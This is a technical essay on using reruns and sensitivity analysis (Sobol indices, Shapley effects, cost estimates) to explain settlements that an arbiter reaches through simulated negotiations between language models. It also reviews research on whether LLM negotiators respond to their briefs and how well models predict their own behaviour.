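A negotiation can diverge in the same way. If A opens at 60 instead of 70, B's model may accept the offer in the second round. If the original talks lasted six rounds, the last four have no counterpart in the replay. Comparing A's final share in the two runs is still valid, but the random numbers from those four rounds no longer help to keep the results close.

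A replay's random draws can stop matching the original's even while both negotiations continue. Suppose token 12 of B's third message is the figure 50 in the original. If the replayed message begins with one extra word, the figure may come at token 13 and get a different random number. Naming the draws by message and token keeps this shift from carrying over into later messages, since the numbering starts again with each message. The designer could also have each model choose its offer in a separate step, with its own named draw, before it writes the message. The draws for the offers would then stay matched for as long as both negotiations last.

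So the correlation is likely to be high when a change affects only the last round and low when it affects the opening. An operator who measures a correlation of 0.8 for one input can't assume the same value for another.

### This run or the average

Reruns can show what happens on average when an input changes, or what would have happened in one particular run if an input had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that people who study language models often confuse the two. The operator can estimate the average effect by running the changed version with fresh random draws as many times as needed, but has to reuse the original draws to find out what would have happened in a particular run.

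Reruns with fresh draws and reruns with the original draws can give very different answers. Suppose A received 48 in a single run and wants to know how much B's claim about the late approval reduced that result. With fresh draws, runs without the claim average 60, so A might conclude that the claim reduced its result by 12. But A's run was unlucky, 7 below the average of 55. If the results with and without the claim follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8 when the draws are the same, replaying A's run without the claim would give about 54.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Most of A's bad luck would carry over, so the claim would account for only about half of the 12.

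A party who asks "why did I get 48?" is asking about that run. If B wants to know whether to mention late approvals in its next dispute, it is asking about the average effect, as is anyone who wants to know whether the arbiter gives weight to claims without evidence. The average effect can be wrong for a particular run. Removing B's claim shifts the settlement by an average of 5 in A's favour, but in about 6% of runs A would have done worse without the claim.

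Unlike the average, the answer for a single run depends on how the software turns probabilities into tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two methods can agree on every probability and still disagree about what would have happened. In the example of the line from 0 to 1, A's opening demand moved from 70 to 60, while the Gumbel-max method would have left a demand of 70 unchanged. No number of ordinary runs can show which answer is right, because both methods produce the same averages.

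Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that stability isn't always appropriate and must be justified in each application. The safest choice for an arbiter is to replay the method that produced the award. Using Gumbel-max to explain an award produced by another method would describe a program the parties never used. The operator should therefore choose the method before the dispute and record it with the seed.

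The choice matters much less if A and B agree to accept the average of 25 runs. The operator can replay all 25 with the same draws but without B's claim. At a correlation of 0.8, the average change would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 thousand, so the average change in those runs would be close to the general effect of 5 thousand.

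## Many inputs at once and the cost of running them

Most disputes involve more than one or two inputs. A and B might state ten between them, including two walk-away values, A's hours, and the date B approved the work. The obvious way to find out which ones mattered is to change one at a time and keep the other nine fixed. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes this as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis. The results are easy to read because, apart from chance, only the changed input can have caused any difference. But inputs can also affect the settlement in combination.

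### What changing one input at a time misses

With walk-away values of 20 for A and 10 for B, the formula arbiter gives A 55. A would receive 75 if A's value rose by 40, or 35 if B's value rose by 40 instead. If both values rose by 40, there would be no deal, because they would add up to 110 and there is only 100 to divide. The separate reruns don't reveal this, since adding their effects, +20 and −20, suggests that A would still get 55.

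Two inputs interact when changing them together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Changing one input at a time leaves more combinations untested as the number of inputs grows. If each input is one dimension of a cube, every possible set of inputs is a point in that cube, and changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, calculate that with ten inputs this method leaves over 99.75% of the cube unexplored. They consider it adequate only for models known to be linear.

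Their criticism is mainly about studies of how uncertain a model's predictions are, where the starting point is just the modeller's best guess. A's starting point is what the two companies actually told the arbiter, so it is sensible to ask "what if I had left out this sentence?" If leaving it out has no effect, that doesn't show the sentence was irrelevant.

Suppose A told a simulated negotiation about its staff's hours but didn't attach the timesheets. These are A's average shares over many runs, with B's claim about the late approval included:

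| | No timesheets | Timesheets attached |
|---|---|---|
| Hours not mentioned | 55 | 55 |
| Hours mentioned | 55 | 65 |

Without B's claim, every figure is 5 higher. Deleting the hours from A's brief changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time report would show their effect as zero. A might then leave the hours out next time, when it does have the timesheets, and lose 10 thousand.

### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

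To account for combinations of inputs, an analyst varies all the inputs together and measures how much of the variation in the result comes from each. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether to include each of the three inputs (the hours, the timesheets and B's claim). A's average share has a mean of 60 and a variance of 25 across the eight equally likely versions.

The first-order Sobol index of input i is

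S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is A's share, X_i is the input, and E[Y | X_i] is the average share when that input is fixed and the others vary. A's share averages 57.5 when B's claim is included and 62.5 when it is left out. The variance of those two numbers is 6.25, which is 25% of the total variance. The hours and the timesheets also account for 25% each, and the interaction between them accounts for the remaining 25%.

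The total Sobol index includes an input's interactions:

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. For the hours, no variance remains if there are no timesheets, and 25 remains if there are. The average is 12.5, or 50% of the total.

Total indices count each interaction more than once, so they can add up to more than 100%. Shapley effects avoid this with a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let c(u) be the share of the variance explained by a set of inputs u, and let k be the number of inputs. The Shapley effect of input i is

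Sh_i = Σ [ |u|! (k − |u| − 1)! / k! ] × [ c(u with i) − c(u) ]

where the sum runs over every set u that leaves out i. In words, the analyst adds the inputs one by one in every possible order, credits each with the extra variance it explains, and averages over the orders. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that when inputs are independent, each one gets its own first-order share plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to.

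| Input | First-order | Total | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's claim | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A's hours | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| A's timesheets | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Sum | 75% | 125% | 100% |

The first-order index helps a party decide which fact to establish before negotiating, because it gives the average reduction in variance from knowing that one input. The total index is useful for deciding whether an input can be left out, since a total of zero means that the input made no difference in any combination. Shapley effects suit a party that wants a single list of shares adding up to 100%.

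These numbers have no sign, so A can't tell from the 25% for B's claim whether the claim helped or hurt. To find out, the analyst can apply the Shapley rule to the settlement itself instead of its variance. A gets 65 with all three inputs in and 60 with all three out. The rule credits +5 to the hours, +5 to the timesheets and −5 to B's claim. In A's actual case, which has no timesheets, the hours get no credit.

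The percentages also depend on how often each input appears. If only one brief in ten came with timesheets, the Shapley effect of the hours would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%, even though the arbiter had not changed. Whoever picks these frequencies can make an input look more or less important. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether an analyst has inflated or deflated the ranges of the inputs.

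Correlated inputs can also mislead. Iooss and Prieur show that an input the model never uses can have a Shapley effect above zero if it is correlated with one the model does use. For example, an arbiter's result might depend only on A's walk-away value, in a set of disputes where hours and walk-away values have a correlation of 0.8. In their two-input example, that correlation gives the unused input, here hours, a Shapley effect of 32% and a first-order index of 64%. Only its total index, which is zero, shows that the model doesn't use it.

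### Counting the runs

Changing ten inputs one at a time takes 11 versions of the dispute, including the original. Running each version 98 times is enough to detect a shift of 2 thousand when the standard deviation is 5 thousand, and takes 1,078 negotiations in total.

Testing ten inputs also means ten chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% error rate and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one useless input appears to matter. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a player's wording affected other players in a social-deduction game between language models. Across 4,335 replays, some changes of style seemed to alter about 4 percentage points more of the other players' votes, but no effect remained statistically significant after correction for the 15 comparisons. For A and B, a simple correction for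 ten tests raises the number of repeats from 98 to about 167, and the total to 1,837.

To compute Sobol indices, the analyst draws two groups of N random input sets. For each of the k inputs, the analyst then copies the first group and replaces only that input's values with those from the second group. This takes N(k + 2) runs, or 6,000 with ten inputs and N = 500. Engineers do this routinely when each run takes little computation. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) reports 20,000 evaluations of a satellite design with 18 uncertain inputs.

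The figure of 6,000 assumes one negotiation per set of inputs, which is risky when the arbiter's results vary by chance. The usual estimate of a total index compares two runs that differ in one input, so it includes luck in that input's effect. If luck and the inputs each contribute a variance of 25, an input that the arbiter ignores appears to have a total index of 50%. If the two runs share random draws, so that their luck has a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 10%. First-order indices don't have this bias.

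An exact Shapley calculation covers every combination of inputs. With each of the ten inputs either included or left out, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and repeating each 98 times takes 100,352 negotiations. That many repeats are necessary only for an accurate figure for each combination. Running each combination once already gives 512 negotiations with any particular input and 512 without it, which is plenty for estimating average effects.

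Testing only a sample of orders takes even fewer runs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used about 440 model calls to explain one prediction with 21 inputs, instead of trying all 2.1 million combinations. For ten inputs, the same method takes 220 calls. But each call in that paper returned a probability directly, whereas each run here would be a whole negotiation with a partly random result.

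### What it costs in money and hours

A price requires some assumptions about the negotiation:

- It lasts 30 turns, with 400 tokens per message. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, gave negotiating models between 384 and 1,024 tokens a turn.
- Each model gets 2,000 tokens of instructions and brief, and receives the whole conversation again at every turn.
- Each model writes 80 tokens a second and takes one second to start, so a negotiation lasts three minutes. The operator runs 50 at once.

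The models write 12,000 tokens in total but read 234,000, because of the resending. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so each negotiation costs $2.35. Reading text cached from the previous turn costs only $0.20 per million tokens. For an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charged 25% extra to put text into the cache. If the same surcharge applies here, caching lowers the cost per negotiation to about $0.79.

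| Design | Negotiations | No caching | With caching | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 98 repeats | 1,078 | $2,500 | $850 | 1.1 |
| Sobol, N = 500 | 6,000 | $14,100 | $4,700 | 6 |
| Every combination, 98 repeats | 100,352 | $236,000 | $79,000 | 100 |

A and B are dividing a $100,000 account. The one-at-a-time design costs less than 1% of the account with caching, and the Sobol design costs just under 5%. Running every combination 98 times would cost most of the account.

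These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three. If each model also wrote 1,000 tokens of private reasoning per turn, the cached price would rise to about $2 per negotiation. Oz notes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of a session's length, because every turn resends everything before it. A 60-turn negotiation would involve reading 3.5 times as much text as a 30-turn one. Anthropic halved its prices for Mythos 5.1 when customers submitted requests in batches, but each turn has to wait for the previous one, so the operator would have to send 30 batches in succession.

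### Spending less on full negotiations

One way to save money is to change several inputs at once in a balanced pattern. Statisticians have standard 12-run patterns for up to 11 inputs, with each input included in half the runs. Repeating such a pattern 17 times takes 204 negotiations, 102 with each of the ten inputs and 102 without it. This gives about the same precision as the 1,078 negotiations and costs about $160. However, the result for each input is an average over many versions of the dispute, not a result for A's own brief. The hours would score 5, although they did nothing for A. The shorter patterns can also make the combined effect of two inputs look like the effect of a third.

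Screening is meant to find inputs that can be ignored. In Morris's method, the operator starts from a random set of inputs and changes them one at a time, keeping each change, until every input has changed once. The operator then repeats this from a new random start. Twenty starts take 20 × 11 = 220 negotiations. For each input, the operator looks at the average size of the change in the settlement and how much that change varies between starts, which may be a sign of interactions. The hours would have an effect of 10 in about half the starts, so the operator would probably notice them.

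If screening left three inputs worth studying, a Sobol design for them would take 2,500 negotiations instead of 6,000. But with a random arbiter, two runs of the same dispute differ by 5.6 thousand on average when the standard deviation is 5 thousand, so even an input with no effect appears to have one of that size. Screening therefore works much better when the runs share their random draws.

*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applied this two-step plan to a simulator of human physiology. Its rules, fixed in advance, allowed at most 1,500 extra runs for the Sobol step, but even the smaller version of that step needed 3,584. According to the paper, the screening also used only runs without errors, so it could not describe conditions in which the simulator often failed. An operator who drops every negotiation that ends in an impasse will similarly miss the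 inputs that prevent deals. Counting an impasse as the party's walk-away value avoids this.

The operator can also stop early. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for testing AI programming tools, sets a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a limit on tokens, then keeps running until the interval is narrow enough or the tokens run out. With a standard deviation of 5 thousand, 98 runs on each side give the difference to within about 1.4 thousand. If the standard deviation is 2.5 thousand, 25 on each side are enough. But the operator can't know the cost in advance, and may stop too soon if the minimum is set too low and the first few results happen to be close together.

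*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes between stopping when an estimate is precise enough and stopping when the evidence favours one answer. With ordinary tests, the second rule easily produces false alarms. An operator who checks five times and stops at the first "significant" result has a false-alarm rate of about 14% instead of 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often someone looks but are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. If the provider updates the model halfway through, neither approach can be trusted.

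Another option is to save the negotiation at each turn and restart from the point where the changed input first matters. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) did this with customer-service conversations in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*. Their token counts were roughly a quarter lower for a restarted conversation than for a full one. The saving is modest because later turns cost more than earlier ones. In the 30-turn example without caching, skipping the first 15 turns saves only 35% of the price.

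Li and colleagues also restarted their games from saved points and reused every response before the first reworded speech. The replays still varied after that point. Even with no speech reworded, 14.2% of votes differed from the original game.

Restarting suits an input that arrives at a known moment, such as an exhibit that B produces in turn 16. It's much less safe for something in a brief. B's model may not mention the late approval until turn 16, but the information was in its brief from the beginning and may have raised its earlier demands. A restart would keep those demands and so understate the effect of the claim.

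### Replacing the arbiter with something cheaper

A smaller model could run the negotiations instead. Oz lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, an eighth of the Fable 5.2 prices. That would cut the cost of the uncached Sobol design from $14,100 to about $1,800.

The best evidence in favour comes from *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), which used small models to work out which parts of a prompt had influenced a large model's answer. The small models' explanations were over 90% as accurate as those made with the large model, at about 11% of the cost. Before relying on a small model, they tested it on up to 50 examples from the same task. For each new input, they checked that both models gave the same answer, and used the large model if the answers differed.

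Their tasks were judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and writing short answers, which are very different from a 30-turn negotiation. Two models could both award A 55 while giving quite different weight to B's claim, so the operator would have to compare how both models respond to some of the same changes, as well as checking that they agree on the original settlement.

Reading the transcripts can't replace that test, because a stand-in has to match the arbiter's settlements and impasses, and its dialogue can sound natural even when the outcomes differ. Andric had five language-model agents negotiate over a regulation for 15 turns. Without a structured notebook for tracking concessions, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode on looked like a convincing negotiator. Its agents gave some ground in 93% of the runs, and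 each run unfolded differently, but all 15 negotiations failed.

The cheapest stand-in is a statistical surrogate, a simple function fitted to the inputs and results of earlier runs. Once fitted, it can estimate the results of millions of what-if cases at almost no cost. Researchers already do this with simulated societies. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) replaced language-model agents with small functions fitted to their decisions, and model calls for the whole study cost a few dollars.

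The accuracy of Shapley effects computed from a surrogate depends on how well the surrogate fits the original model. Iooss and Prieur fitted a surrogate to a standard test function with three inputs. Its predictive score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 with 50 runs, 0.88 with 100 and 0.98 with 200. The Shapley effects were accurate enough at 0.98 but got worse quickly as the score fell. A negotiation with ten inputs and some randomness would probably need many more runs, because the test function had fewer inputs and no randomness.

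The explanation may describe the surrogate rather than the arbiter. Suppose the operator fits a function that adds up a separate effect for each input. For the hours, the timesheets and B's claim, the best such function captures 75% of the variance, but it gives the hours a fixed effect of 5. The operator therefore tells A that mentioning the hours was worth 5 thousand, when the arbiter gave A nothing for them. The function also shows no interactions between inputs, but this would be true for any arbiter because the function can't represent interactions.

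Running the surrogate more times reduces the sampling error and makes the interval very narrow, but it doesn't reduce the surrogate's own error. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) separates these two errors, and a settlement report should too. Past disputes are also poor training data if parties with good timesheets tend to have strong cases as well, because the surrogate can't separate the effects of the two on the arbiter's decision. *APS* (2026) notes that a surrogate for language-model agents generally needs retraining for a new model or prompt format.

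*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends using approximations that take little compute for a broad search and the full simulation for confirmation. An arbiter following this advice would use the surrogate to identify inputs that may matter, then run real negotiations to test every statement that goes to a party. Checking one statement takes 98 runs on each side and costs about $155 with caching.

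### Who pays

The price of a rerun depends on the length of the negotiation and the number of inputs, and hardly at all on the sum in dispute. The $850 for the one-at-a-time design is easy to justify when $100,000 is at stake, but it would be 17% of the sum in a $5,000 dispute, and most parties would not pay it.

If each party pays for its own reruns, the richer one learns more. Suppose A can afford all ten tests and B can afford none. A finds out which of B's claims cost A money and can focus on attacking those. A can also show only the results that suit it. Ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so A may well have something to show. B has no results of its own to answer with and may not realise it is at a disadvantage.

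Anthropic saw something similar in Project Deal, its office marketplace for AI agents. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got objectively better outcomes, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those with weaker agents didn't realize they were doing worse. That inequality was in the negotiating, but the poorer party would find unequal access to explanations at least as hard to notice.

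Requiring the party that asks for a rerun to share the results would make it harder to use them selectively. But each company may then wait for the other to pay for a rerun, and the results can reveal confidential inputs such as a walk-away value. Charging the party whose challenge fails would discourage weak challenges, but it would also deter the poorer party more than the richer one.

It would be fairer to include a fixed number of reruns in the arbiter's fee and let each party choose its own. If each party asked two questions, the operator would run the original dispute 98 times and each of the four changed versions 98 times, for a total of 490 negotiations. At the cached price, these would cost about $390, or $195 per company. If even that is too much for a small dispute, the operator could spread the cost across all its cases or offer each party one question. Parties could still buy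 extra tests, but the operator should tell both sides how many each party ran, so that nobody mistakes the best of ten results for the only result.

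## Whether the simulated negotiators respond to what the parties said

Rerunning a simulated negotiation is worthwhile only if the settlement depends on what the parties told the arbiter. A bargaining formula guarantees this for the inputs it contains, but a negotiation between two language models doesn't, because the models can generate fluent text about A's priorities and still settle on a figure that has little to do with them.

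### Priorities and opening prices

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce tested this with a simulated car sale. The language model Qwen3-235B played both the buyer and the seller, who negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in allowance and warranty. For each trial, the researchers gave each side random private weights for how much it cared about each term. They scored each deal for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible outcome for that side).

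They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, which differed in who received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted lowered the seller's score by 0.044 and raised the buyer's by 0.069, even though this knowledge should help the seller. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, and it shrank to 0.016 when the researchers switched to DeepSeek-R1. The buyer's gain was almost the same with both models.

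The scores also seem to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as 0, the buyer's average with Qwen hardly changes when the seller learns the buyer's priorities (0.57 and 0.56), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The safest conclusion is that the information didn't help the seller.

Halfway through the talks, the informed models identified the other side's main priorities in their reasoning with over 70% accuracy. In one trial, the buyer's model listed the seller's three main priorities (a higher price, a sedan and annual servicing) before anyone had made an offer. But the models rarely used this information to trade concessions. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the average price when the buyer gave way instead. Cosentino and colleagues then made each model state what it would concede and what it would request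 in return before every offer, but the deals became no more efficient.

In the 123 trials where the parties negotiated over a sedan, pooled from all four conditions, the final price tracked the first price proposed and was only weakly related to the weight either side put on price.

The link may be weak partly because the briefs didn't give the models their own weights as numbers, only a list that sorted the terms into critical, important and flexible. A seller whose weight on price rose from 0.35 to 0.55 could have received the same brief. An arbiter that turns A's 100 priority points into words like these loses information before the talks begin.

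Suppose A and B's arbiter behaved like this simulation. A reruns the division of the test rig and the computing cluster with 45 points on the rig instead of 70. The Nash formula would give A some cluster time as well, but the simulated package barely changes. Then the operator restores A's points and reruns the division of the 100 thousand, with A's model opening at 80 instead of 70. A's final sum rises by several thousand. A would learn that the outcome depended much more on the number its model picked in the first message than on the priorities A had carefully chosen.

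Changing which option a party prefers might still have a visible effect. When the buyer and seller wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or servicing, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. So a rerun in which the buyer prefers a different interior could well change the terms, even if a rerun that changed only how much the buyer cared about price did not. The study didn't vary the parties' walk-away values separately, so it doesn't show how changing them would affect a rerun.

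### Whether the opening number is the cause

A strong link between the first price and the last doesn't prove that one caused the other. The first price might reflect the brief, in which case a party's inputs would affect the settlement through that price.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. When the buyer's model moved first, the quantity in its opening offer had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantity. But buyers with high demand opened at 78 units on average and buyers with low demand at 42, so the opening offers contained information about the buyers' needs. One would expect a correlation this high from a simulation that works well.

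Experiments that set the opening price directly provide better evidence of anchoring, the pull of a first number on later ones. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), simulated sellers of a camera opened at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes sellers instructed to use an anchor. They got higher prices when GPT-4o played both sides, but in 32 of 50 selected cases the buyer was more satisfied than without the anchor. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was harder to anchor. As the buyer, it agreed on a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases. In one apartment negotiation, GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

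An operator can separate the two explanations with two sets of reruns. In the first, the operator changes A's priorities and lets A's model set a new opening. In the second, the operator makes the same change but holds the opening at 70. If the settlement moves only in the first set, A's priorities affect it only through the opening. If it moves in neither, the priorities don't affect it, at least for a change of that size.

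### When every run ends in an impasse

A settlement can also fail to respond to what the parties said because the talks make no progress. This happened in Andric's negotiations over regulations, where all but one of the 315 runs without structured notes failed. In the scenario where DeepSeek V3.2 negotiated most convincingly, at least one side was still explicitly rejecting a core demand in the final turns of every run.

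GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode failed more obviously. Every agent made a counter-offer on every turn in all 45 runs. In one set of 15 runs, the amount of outside attention on the talks took 12 different values, but the sequence of moves was the same every time.

Agreement was possible under these rules. The same models reached it in 141 of 180 runs when each agent kept short notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its opponents and the open issues. Giving the agents ready-made notes didn't help. Andric also wrote simple programs without a language model, and the one that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs.

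One objection is that holding out may have been sensible, since an authority would decide any open issue at no loss to the parties. The programs show that ordinary strategies could reach a deal, but not that the deal was better for anyone, because the scenarios had no payoffs.

Now suppose A and B's simulated talks always collapse, so A gets the 20 from its lawsuit in every run. A still gets 20 if the operator deletes the sentence about staff hours or B's claim about the late approval. Because the results never vary, a report would show an effect of exactly zero for each deletion, with apparently perfect precision. A reader would conclude that the arbiter had considered the hours and given them no weight, when no argument could have changed the result.

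Varying the walk-away value would be even more misleading. If A's value rises from 20 to 30, A's result rises by the full 10, twice as much as under the Nash formula. A gets more only because it is going to court with a better lawsuit, but the arbiter looks highly responsive. Changes to B's walk-away value have no effect on A's result. A slope of one for a party's own value and zero for the other side's is good evidence that the talks are failing.

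Andric's scenarios had five agents, several issues and no prices, which probably made agreement harder. Two-party bargaining over money usually succeeds. In Liang and Xu's experiments, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal.

### What newer models respond to

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found one input with a clear effect, the patience score that the instructions gave each side. This score set how quickly a deal lost value to that side as the talks continued. Buyers received 40% of the gains when the seller was much more patient, and 71% when the buyer was. Theory predicts 13% and 91%, so the buyers' share changed in the right direction but by only about 40% of the predicted amount.

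The paper's analysis explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. The other 85% came from factors the analysis left out, such as the model's provider, and from chance.

The strongest models also stayed within the parties' limits. Every model had instructions to refuse loss-making contracts. The weakest group accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top group never did. So a current model is at least likely to reject an offer that is worse than no deal.

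Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain over a price against a programmed opponent. The researchers knew the opponent's private limit, urgency and attitude, but the models did not. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but these 12 models captured 52% to 69% of the available gain. All 13 did worse when the opponent's wording contained useful hints about its attitude.

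The researchers then gave the models the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden traits, which closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a computed reference strategy. Revealing the actual traits closed the whole gap. Grok 4.20 also roughly matched the reference with the same information. GPT-4o-mini improved very little, so the ability to use a plainly stated fact seems to have come with newer models.

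This result is more encouraging than the one from the car sale, but it concerns a single price and a fact about the opponent's limit. Using a list of priorities across ten terms is harder. For A, a walk-away value stated as a number is more likely to affect the simulated negotiators than a hint in a covering letter.

### Whether real negotiators would have reacted the same way

Even a simulation that responds to every input may respond differently from people. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared simulated behaviour with human behaviour using REFLEX, a benchmark based on 30 classic social science experiments. Each experiment changed one social factor, such as a penalty or what people could see of each other's actions, and had a known effect on human behaviour. The researchers asked eight models to predict the direction of each effect. They also had the models play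 the participants, with and without the change, and measured how they behaved.

The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing would give about 0. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 at judging the effects and 0.453 at reproducing them in simulations. In its simulations, 66% of results had the right direction, 21% had the wrong one, and the rest showed no effect. All eight models were better at judging than at simulating. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.800 at judging and 0.293 at simulating, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.647 and 0.260.

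Zheng and colleagues explain how a model can predict people's behavior and still fail to act like them. Suppose people cooperate only if they believe it pays, and a policy raises the share who believe this from a quarter to three quarters. Cooperation then rises by the same amount. But a model might hold the same beliefs and always cooperate because its training made it agreeable. The policy would then have no effect in the simulation, although the model could have predicted its effect on people.

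Errors can also build up as simulated participants react to one another. The simulations did worse on experiments with more steps between the change and the outcome, which suggests they would have trouble with a negotiation of 30 turns. GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across five rewordings of the instruction that set up the participants' roles.

The benchmark has weaknesses. It takes the correct direction of each effect from a single study. Models may also have read about these well-known experiments in training, which would probably help them more with judging than with simulating. But the results are recent, and the gap appears in every model.

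Suppose removing B's claim about the late approval raises A's average by 5 thousand. The operator can tell A that the claim lowered its simulated settlement, but not that the claim would have cost it money in a real negotiation with B's managers. If the simulation were as reliable as GLM-5.3's on REFLEX, about one in four of the simulated effects would be in the wrong direction. An operator who wants to know how people would react may do better to ask a model directly than to have models simulate the negotiation.

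### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Asking the arbiter about itself takes a single question, while testing one statement with reruns takes about 200 negotiations. However, models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found this in 2025 when they asked models to propose changes to their own inputs. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but the answer to its new version was 22.

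*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When the researchers asked whether the edit would change the answer, both models answered no.

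A high success rate at such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple rule of this kind, and found that the models had some skill, but not much.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared asking a model what it would decide without certain information with rerunning it without that information. GPT-4.1 made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and the study measured how strongly it leaned towards yes. Mentioning the person's race and gender shifted this measure by 3.85 on average. When GPT-4.1 was asked to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, the gap grew to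 9.24, so its guess about its own unbiased decision was less accurate than its ordinary decision. Showing it what a fresh copy of itself had decided without those details, which amounts to a rerun, did reduce the bias.

Training can improve self-prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the results of thousands of prompt edits, and the models became much better at predicting the results of new edits. But a model trained on another model's results predicted that model just as well as it predicted itself, so the skill didn't seem to come from special access to its own workings. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports some evidence for such access. After training had slightly changed a model's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour it had learned to predict.

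A further difficulty for A and B is that their settlement comes from two models. If each model is given only one brief, the model playing A lacks the information to determine how the model playing B would have reacted to a different offer.

The models' answers are still useful for choosing what to rerun. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated investigator that reads a model's responses, proposes a cause for an odd one and tests it with 5 to 15 edits. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Each investigation cost $1 to $2. Investigating a whole negotiation would cost far more because every test involves many turns, but a model would still suggest possible causes and reruns would determine which are real.

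### A set of tests for the arbiter

The operator should test the arbiter before the parties rely on it, and again after every update to the model. A useful set of tests includes changes that should move the settlement, changes that should not, and runs with the two parties' positions swapped.

| Change | What should happen | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A's walk-away value rises from 20 to 60 | A gets at least 60, or there is no deal | A still gets about 55 |
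| Both walk-away values rise to 60 | No deal | Any deal |
| A moves its points from the rig to the cluster | A gets more cluster time | The package stays the same |
| The companies exchange names in every document | No change | The settlement moves |
| The exhibits appear in reverse order | No change | The settlement moves |
| B's model makes the first offer instead of A's | No change | The first speaker gains |
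| The instructions use different words for the same rules | No change | The settlement moves |
| The model that played A gets B's brief, and the reverse | Each company gets the same as before | The sums stay with the models |
| Both models get identical briefs | 50 each on average | One side regularly gets more |

The changes in the first three rows are deliberately large because the effect of a small one, such as a rise from 20 to 22, could easily get lost among the random differences between runs. If a rise from 20 to 60 doesn't change the settlement, the arbiter has a serious problem. These tests also guard against false zeros from failed talks. If no change to any input moves the settlement, the operator can't treat the lack of a name effect as evidence of fairness.

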